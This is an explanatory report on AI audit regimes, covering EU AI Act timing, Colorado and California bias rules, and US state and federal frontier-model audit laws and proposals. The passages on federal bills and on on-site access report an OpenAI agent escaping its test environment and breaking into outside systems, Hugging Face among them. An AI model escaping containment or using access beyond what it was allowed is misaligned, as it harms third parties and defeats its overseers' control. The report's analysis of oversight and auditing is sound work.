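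The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of those supports. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties could begin before the standards are available.

Delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exception. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring screener that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay there for years without a conformity assessment. Most AI developers update their products often, which should limit the exception, but the exception also gives them a reason to describe each update as minor.

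### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the broadest US state law on the subject in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems in employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care and public services to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that a deployer could show reasonable care through a risk management programme, an annual impact assessment and disclosure to consumers.

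Colorado's statute required impact assessments, not bias audits, and commentators disagree about whether this amounted to an audit mandate. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes it as one. Under section 6-1-1703(3), the deployer or a contractor it hired had to assess each system every year. HR Dive adds that a new assessment was due within 90 days of a modification, though the statute applied this only to intentional and substantial modifications. The assessment had to analyse foreseeable risks of discrimination, describe the steps taken against them, and list the metrics used to evaluate the system. The attorney general could demand to see it. The law did not require an independent auditor, selection rates by group or publication of the assessment, so a deployer could have met the duty with either a thorough statistical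 test or a few pages of prose.

Legislators began trying to revise the law almost as soon as the governor, Jared Polis, signed it, and they moved its start from February to June 30, 2026. That spring Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side. A central claim was that the law violated developers' right to free speech by making them build a preference for diversity into their products. The law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 with a temporary restraining order. The attorney general also said he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The suit shows how quickly a legal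 challenge can stop a duty to assess discrimination, but it is weak evidence that such duties are unlawful, because no court finally decided whether they violate free speech.

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and contains no duty to test, assess or audit. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. They may then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers the system's intended uses, the categories of training data and its known limitations and risks.

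The word "known" weakens that last duty, because a developer that never tests its screener for a gap between men and women may have no risk to disclose. But another part of the law gives developers some reason to test, since they may have to pay for their share of any harm. In a discrimination suit, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a contract cannot shift one party's liability for its own acts to the other.

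Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though not if it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. With so little staff, the state will probably depend on complaints, and people can more easily complain about a missing notice than about a hidden disparity.

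Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's challenge could still delay the start, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that there was nothing left to litigate because the new law lacks the diversity language.

### California's employment rules

The California Civil Rights Council's employment rules, in effect since October 1, 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The rules do not require anyone to test a system, but a court hearing a discrimination case may consider evidence of anti-bias testing or the lack of it. Relevant factors include the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the employer's response to them.

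Some lawyers told Bloomberg Government that this was a "backdoor mandate" for audits. That is a fair description for a large employer that expects lawsuits, since going to court without an audit would be risky. But the rules reward employers for acting on the results as well as for testing. Suppose the employer using the hiring screener finds an impact ratio of 0.80, investigates, and replaces an input that had no bearing on the job. The audit would then help its defence. If the employer files the result away instead, the same audit could help the plaintiff prove that it knew about the disparity. New York's law treats both responses the same, as long as the employer publishes the results.

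The weakness of California's approach is that an employer that thinks a lawsuit is unlikely can skip the audit and save the cost, and the earlier cases suggest that such an employer is often right about the risk.

### Federal proposals and government systems

Democrats in Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it has not become law. Recent versions would have the Federal Trade Commission require large companies to assess automated systems used in critical decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, before and after deployment. The companies would do the assessments themselves and send summaries to the commission, which would put limited information in a public database. This approach would be closer to Colorado's first law than to New York's audit.

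A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires US agencies to check their own "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use and complete an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. They publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of waivers but face no fines. M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum and dropped its separate requirement to look for discrimination between groups.

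Canada has a similar but more open rule for federal departments. Before launching an automated decision system, a department must complete a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels, including peer review. Private companies have no equivalent duty because a bill that would have regulated their high-impact systems lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

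South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to private companies, and its high-impact category includes hiring and loan decisions. Companies must manage risks, provide for human oversight and keep documents. They must only make an effort to carry out impact assessments, though as an incentive, public bodies are told to favour products that have been assessed. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any.

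### Are US states moving from audits to disclosure?

Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that states were turning from bias audit mandates to transparency. It cited Colorado's new law, a similar Connecticut bill then awaiting the governor's signature, and notice rules in Illinois and California. These states are moving towards transparency, but none of them had required employers in general to commission independent bias audits. Colorado dropped a self-assessment requirement. The only audit mandate in the article, New York City's, is still in force and has always required some disclosure too.

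Some state duties to check for bias have also survived. Colorado's new law leaves in place a separate statute that requires insurers to check whether their models discriminate unfairly. California's privacy agency requires businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions. The Connecticut bill, like California's employment rules, would let a company use a bias audit in its defence. States are making audits optional for most employers while giving them legal reasons to do them.

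Supporters of disclosure argue mainly that notices are cheap. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senate majority leader who sponsored the new law, said it protected consumers without being onerous for business. Notices also work for any kind of system and spare the state from having to define fairness. They can help individuals directly, since someone a company rejected because of a wrong date in a file can have it corrected. Politics mattered at least as much as these arguments. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, urged Colorado to drop the assessment duties, and the White House was trying to override some state AI laws.

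Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, doubts that notices will protect many people. He argues that AI is now so common that being told about it means little, and that companies don't understand their tools well enough to know whether the tools discriminate. The definitions may also let companies avoid the duty. Cody Barela, a technology lawyer in Denver, expects some developers to say that their product merely organises applications and so does not "materially influence" a decision.

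Klein's point about companies' ignorance is the best argument for an audit duty, because a company cannot disclose a disparity it has never measured. Under Colorado's law, a woman rejected by the hiring screener would learn that software scored her, but not that it selected men at a higher rate. Still, Colorado's notices and records, which companies must keep for three years, could settle early in a lawsuit whether software scored the applicants, a question still open in Mobley's case. Klein expects such information to accumulate and lead to a "reckoning", but the reckoning would come only after the system had rejected people.

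## Audit duties for the most capable AI models

Illinois is the only US state that requires the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor, but a company can still release a model before the auditor has looked at it. Bills in Congress would require a check before release, but none has become law. For now, outside checks before release mostly depend on voluntary agreements.

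This is how the laws and proposals stood in early December 2026:

| Law or proposal | Status | Who checks the developer | What must happen before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | No outsider | The developer publishes a report by the release date |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No outsider | The developer publishes a report by the release date |
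| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from January 2028 | An independent auditor, yearly | The developer publishes a report by the release date |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | An auditor, if the developer chooses to hire one | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No approval, though a court could block release |
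| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Private verifiers | No approval, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Private verifiers | The developer obtains approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | The government tests the model and can block release |

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, so a small laboratory with an equally powerful model would not need an auditor.

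The law covers catastrophic risk, not discrimination. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

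From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model. The company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

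The auditor checks whether the company has kept its own promises and met the law's disclosure rules, not whether the model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework says that it will test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons, and will add safeguards before releasing any model that scores above a certain limit. The auditor can ask for the test results, the release date and the record of who approved the release. If the model scored below the limit, the developer has complied, even if most experts think the limit is far too high. If the developer skipped the test, the auditor must report it, but the report may come months after the public began using the model. A developer that releases four models in a year needs only one audit, and the law doesn't require it to wait for the result before releasing them.

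The law requires a transparency report for each new model that summarizes the developer's risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. But the developer writes the report itself and may publish it on the day of release.

An audit of this kind can only be as demanding as the framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that several companies' existing frameworks contain commitments that no auditor can meaningfully check, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since precise ones are easier to break.

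The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the law. The law does not expressly mention access to the model itself. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets that a rival or a hostile government would want, but an auditor without copies will find it harder to defend a critical finding.

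As in New York City, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's results. The auditor must employ or contract with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

The auditor's report must say whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The California Legislature's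 *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general see the unredacted report on request.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the law requires to be audited, so a developer may worry more about an embarrassing published report.

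### The disclosure laws of California and New York

DLA Piper describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as very similar to the Illinois law in scope and substance, apart from the audit. All three require large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and report serious safety incidents and catastrophic-risk assessments to the state. Where the other two laws differ, Illinois mostly took the stricter provision, such as California's protection for whistleblowers and New York's higher penalty for repeat violations.

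Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check that what it publishes is true. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore presents the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but the NYU centre says that negotiators removed it after months of talks heavily influenced by the industry.

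A published framework still lets a journalist or former employee compare a company's conduct with its promises, and California protects employees who speak up. But outsiders cannot demand the results of a test the company says it ran, while an Illinois auditor can.

### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. The two laws regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

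SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. California's Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria and application process by January 1, 2028. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires an applicant to submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and requires the agency to consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending organisations or removing their designation.

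AB 1405 applies to AI auditors more generally. The agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. People can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also includes an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

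Both laws define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might examine whether a developer has a working procedure for reporting safety incidents, but would not have to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon. An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final definition is much easier for an auditor to apply, but it leaves out whether the model is dangerous, which most people would want to know. The definition is also not limited to frontier models, so it could cover some audits of ordinary business software.

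The legislature also dropped a large incentive for certification. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence, and later a presumption of reasonable care, in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such lawsuits.

OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The company gave up little by supporting them, since neither law requires it to be audited. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the Illinois bill, which does require OpenAI to undergo an audit.

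The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to let companies reuse audits they have commissioned under similar requirements. A company that operates in several states could still face different rules about who may audit it.

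### The federal proposals

The first detailed proposal in Congress for auditing frontier developers was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have required the largest developers to hire government-licensed private verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the draft, says the verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that drew heavy criticism.

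Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version would have required an annual independent audit of any developer that had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* says the bill would still have overridden new state laws on auditing. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place.

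*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations to assess it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards.

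The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would require an outside assessment before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act rely mainly on continuing oversight, with a power to intervene. That power could stop a release, but only if someone recognised the danger in time. An annual audit might come too late, and a company has little reason to volunteer information about the danger. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, proposed in July, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

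An incident that same month showed that a first check at public release can come too late. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a company evaluation and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. One of the two models the agent used was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the evaluation. Approval before public release would not have prevented this. The SAFE AI Act's testing would happen earlier, before internal deployment, but evaluators would still have to contain the model while they tested it. Illinois instead requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use.

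The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, six months after the first Illinois audits could begin.

### Government testing and embedded assessors

Some testing before release already happens by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order shortly before June 4, 2026, that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

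In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse a government that can hold up their products. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. Without a statute that sets the tests and the pass mark, developers and the public can't easily tell whether such decisions are based on safety or politics.

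In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord had no deadlines at first, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. The accord does not set a date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

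Two developers have gone further by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

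Delays matter most when a model is close to release, since a warning is much less useful to the public once the model is on sale. Redactions are harder to avoid, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a fairly strict rule that Anthropic has proposed for mandatory evaluations. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review. They would also say publicly whether the developer's redactions were appropriate, which the Illinois law does not require auditors to do.

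Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups similarly argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also wants a legal duty. In June, he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government block any model that fails.

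### Are there enough auditors?

Opponents of mandatory audits say hardly anyone is available to carry them out. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that registering auditors without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

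The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the duty will create demand for the missing expertise. It adds that Illinois's requirement is modest, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without a settled way to measure whether a model is safe.

Auditors in other fields routinely check whether a company followed a written procedure, and many could establish whether a test took place before a release. But they would need specialist help to notice that the test was too easy, or that the developer had tested an outdated version of the model. Illinois requires auditors to have that expertise, but also to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI safety. California's criteria may help, but they are due the same day the Illinois duty starts, and the registry is due a year later.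 Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study how to license such auditors.

Supporters often point to financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape the state laws, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that accounting firms stake their reputations on each audit, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving the books while Enron was paying it. Fear of losing a reputation deters bad audits only if someone eventually discovers them. People tend to discover false accounts when the company runs out of money, but they may never discover a skipped safety test unless a disaster follows.

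The shortage is a more serious objection to laws that would make release depend on an auditor's judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation because its audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. Under the MONITOR Act, a mistaken verifier could hold back a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The Washington Examiner article argues instead that the government should license private verifiers because the tests do not exist and someone has to build them quickly. That is a reasonable argument for funding verifiers and letting them practise, but a weaker one for treating their early verdicts as proof that a model is safe.

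The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI show that some qualified people exist, but METR appears on both companies' lists, which suggests that the pool is small. If the same few organisations examine every major developer, a method that misses a danger at one company will probably miss it at the others.

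## Setting up an audit: scope, auditor, access and data

An audit's conclusions apply only to the system the auditor examined, so the plan must define that system exactly. For the hiring screener, the plan must specify the model version, the threshold, what recruiters do with the results, and which applicants the employer will screen.

### Deciding what to audit

An auditor who examines only the scores can miss harm that the threshold causes. Suppose the screener scores applicants from 0 to 100. Of the 200 men in the trial, 100 score 80 and 100 score 50. Of the 200 women, 80 score 80 and 120 score 55. Both groups average 65, so a comparison of average scores shows no difference. But the employer's threshold for an interview is 70, so it interviews 50% of the men and 40% of the women. With the same scores and a threshold of 52, it would have interviewed every woman and half the men.

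*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) treats a gap in average scores as only a proxy for a gap in decisions. New York City's test for tools that only produce scores has a similar weakness. It compares how often each group scores above the median, which may reveal little about an employer that interviews only the top 5%. If the employer has not chosen a threshold, or will vary it from job to job, the auditor can test a range of thresholds and state that range in the report.

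Recruiters can also create a gap or widen one. If they look through the rejected applications and advance 20 men but no women, the final selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.67. A test of the software would not show this, so the auditor has to watch recruiters use the screener in a trial, or at least interview them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes a useful template for this, a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, with interview questions for each person.

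The test applicants should resemble the people who will apply. A screener that treats men and women alike when they apply for accounting jobs may not do so for nursing jobs, where career histories differ. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to match real conditions of use as closely as is practical. This advice is about testing what language models can do, but it applies just as well to a bias audit.

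A narrow scope makes an audit cheaper and its result easier to act on, but it may exclude the main problem. O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed assessments can neglect the harms that most affect people. An auditor who leaves out age or disability should say so next to the result, where a buyer will see it.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

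An auditor whom the client picks and pays may go easy on that client to be hired again. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have AI companies pay into a common fund. Either arrangement would make auditors less dependent on money from the company they audit. Until one exists, the audit contract has to protect the auditor's independence. It can fix the fee in advance, let the auditor choose the tests, and bar the client from cancelling publication after seeing a draft.

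An auditor's independence also depends on its other ties to the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside frontier developers, sets three conditions. The developer must not own or govern the evaluator, the two must have no other significant business together, and no payment may depend on the findings.

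The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, whose checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who have just left the company or are about to join it. One evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the correct answer on the checklist was "No". The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, though nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

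A client can easily close these gaps by asking about past jobs, pending offers and competitors. Bak-Coleman also raises the harder problem that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back. Disclosure can't fix that, but a legal right of access could, because the developer would no longer decide who returns.

Existing standards help an auditor organise the work, but they do not supply a pass mark:

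- ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, and internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's selection rates.
- IEEE 7003, from the engineers' association IEEE, deals specifically with bias. It has developers identify the people a system affects, check how well the data represents them, and record their decisions in a "bias profile" that they update over the system's life. The developer still has to choose the fairness measure and decide how large a gap to accept.
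- The EU standards in preparation, including ones on quality management and bias, will matter more legally. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard benefits from a presumption that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. Until those standards arrive, developers must justify their own limits.

No credential yet guarantees a good auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work in this field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. A client will probably learn more from an auditor's earlier reports than from credentials.

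### Agreeing on access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, and the main ones let an auditor answer quite different questions about the screener.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Questions it can answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The output for each input the auditor submits | Do men and women in the test group pass at different rates? Does changing the recorded sex change these decisions? | Why a gap exists, and what happens on inputs nobody tried |
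| Weights ("white-box") | The model's adjustable numbers and internal calculations, and the ability to train it further | Which inputs drive the score? Do the internal calculations reveal an applicant's sex? | Why the developer built the model this way |
| Code, training data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Source code, datasets, design records and internal test results | Did old hiring decisions bias the training data? Did the developer find a gap and ignore it? | How the finished system behaves |

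*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access is the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself. Casper and colleagues explain why it is often not enough. Auditors can't try every input, so queries can prove that a fault exists but can't normally prove that there are none. If the product has a filter in front of the model, the auditor can't test the two separately with queries alone. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct those outputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

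A system can also be biased even if it passes a simple statistical test. The screener could penalise career breaks and select men and women at equal rates if it also rewarded another trait that is more common among women. Women with career breaks would still be at a disadvantage.

Access to the weights can give auditors stronger evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is better evidence against pandering than a set of harmless replies. A safety auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether dangerous abilities resurface.

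More recent experiments suggest that access to weights matters less for measuring a gap between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small classifiers and trained software to estimate each one's gap between two groups. They varied the number of queries, the size of the estimating software and how much of the classifier it could access. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the estimating software was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which queries already reveal.

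Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a larger benefit from a small increase in access. They audited models that predict income from census data, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. For one model with a gap of 9.2 points, an auditor who saw only decisions needed 2,349 queries on average, while one who saw the model's raw scores needed 708. But the raw-score test measured the gap in scores, which can differ from the gap in decisions, as the threshold example shows.

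For a bias audit on a limited budget, then, more test applicants are probably more useful than access to the weights. The auditor should still ask for the training data and documents, since neither experiment examined why a gap existed. Access to a model's internals can help more in safety audits. When Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies by language models, 100 transcripts plus one internal layer worked slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without it. Even with full access, the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were missing from their training.

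Developers resist deeper access because a leak could expose trade secrets or a dangerous model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk, such as secure rooms at the developer's offices and software that lets auditors run tests on the model's weights without copying them. In one version, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs them on the real model and data.

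The conditions of an on-site audit can matter as much as the level of access. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Goyal and colleagues report that they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. An audit report should state such limits so that readers don't assume that areas the auditors didn't examine are free of problems.

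### Finding demographic data before launch

A new system has no users to ask about their sex or race, so the auditor is left with four main sources of this data, each with its own errors.

The auditor can run the screener on old applications in which people stated their sex. This is usually the best starting point, but some people will have left the question blank, and past applicants may differ from future ones, especially if the employer's reputation discouraged women from applying. The auditor must also exclude applications that the developer used for training, because a model often performs better on its training data.

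Volunteers can supply their CVs and personal details for the test, but they may not be typical. Suppose half the men in the trial volunteer, regardless of their scores. Among the women, volunteers include 60 of the 80 the screener would select but only 60 of the 120 it would reject. The selection rate among volunteers is then 50% for both sexes, so the test misses the gap in the full group, where the rate is 50% for men and 40% for women.

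**Inferred attributes.** Software can guess sex from first names, or race from surnames and addresses. If it gets the sex of 10% of each group wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to score, the apparent selection rates become 49% for men and 41% for women. The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.84, so the screener looks fairer than it is. If the mistakes are concentrated among people with unusually high or low scores, they can make the screener look either more or less fair than it is. New York City forbids such guesses in its mandatory audits.

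**Synthetic cases.** The auditor can invent pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's recorded sex and check whether the decision changes. This detects direct use of sex well but proxies poorly. For example, if both applicants in every pair have unbroken careers, the test can't detect a penalty for career breaks. Invented applications also can't show how often real women would pass, because the auditor chose the mix of strong and weak candidates.

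For the screener, the auditor could calculate selection rates from old applications and use synthetic pairs to test whether the screener directly uses an applicant's sex. The report should give the number of applicants whose sex is unknown.

### The EU rule on sensitive data

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion but not sex or age. The screener's auditor can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups or study disabled applicants.

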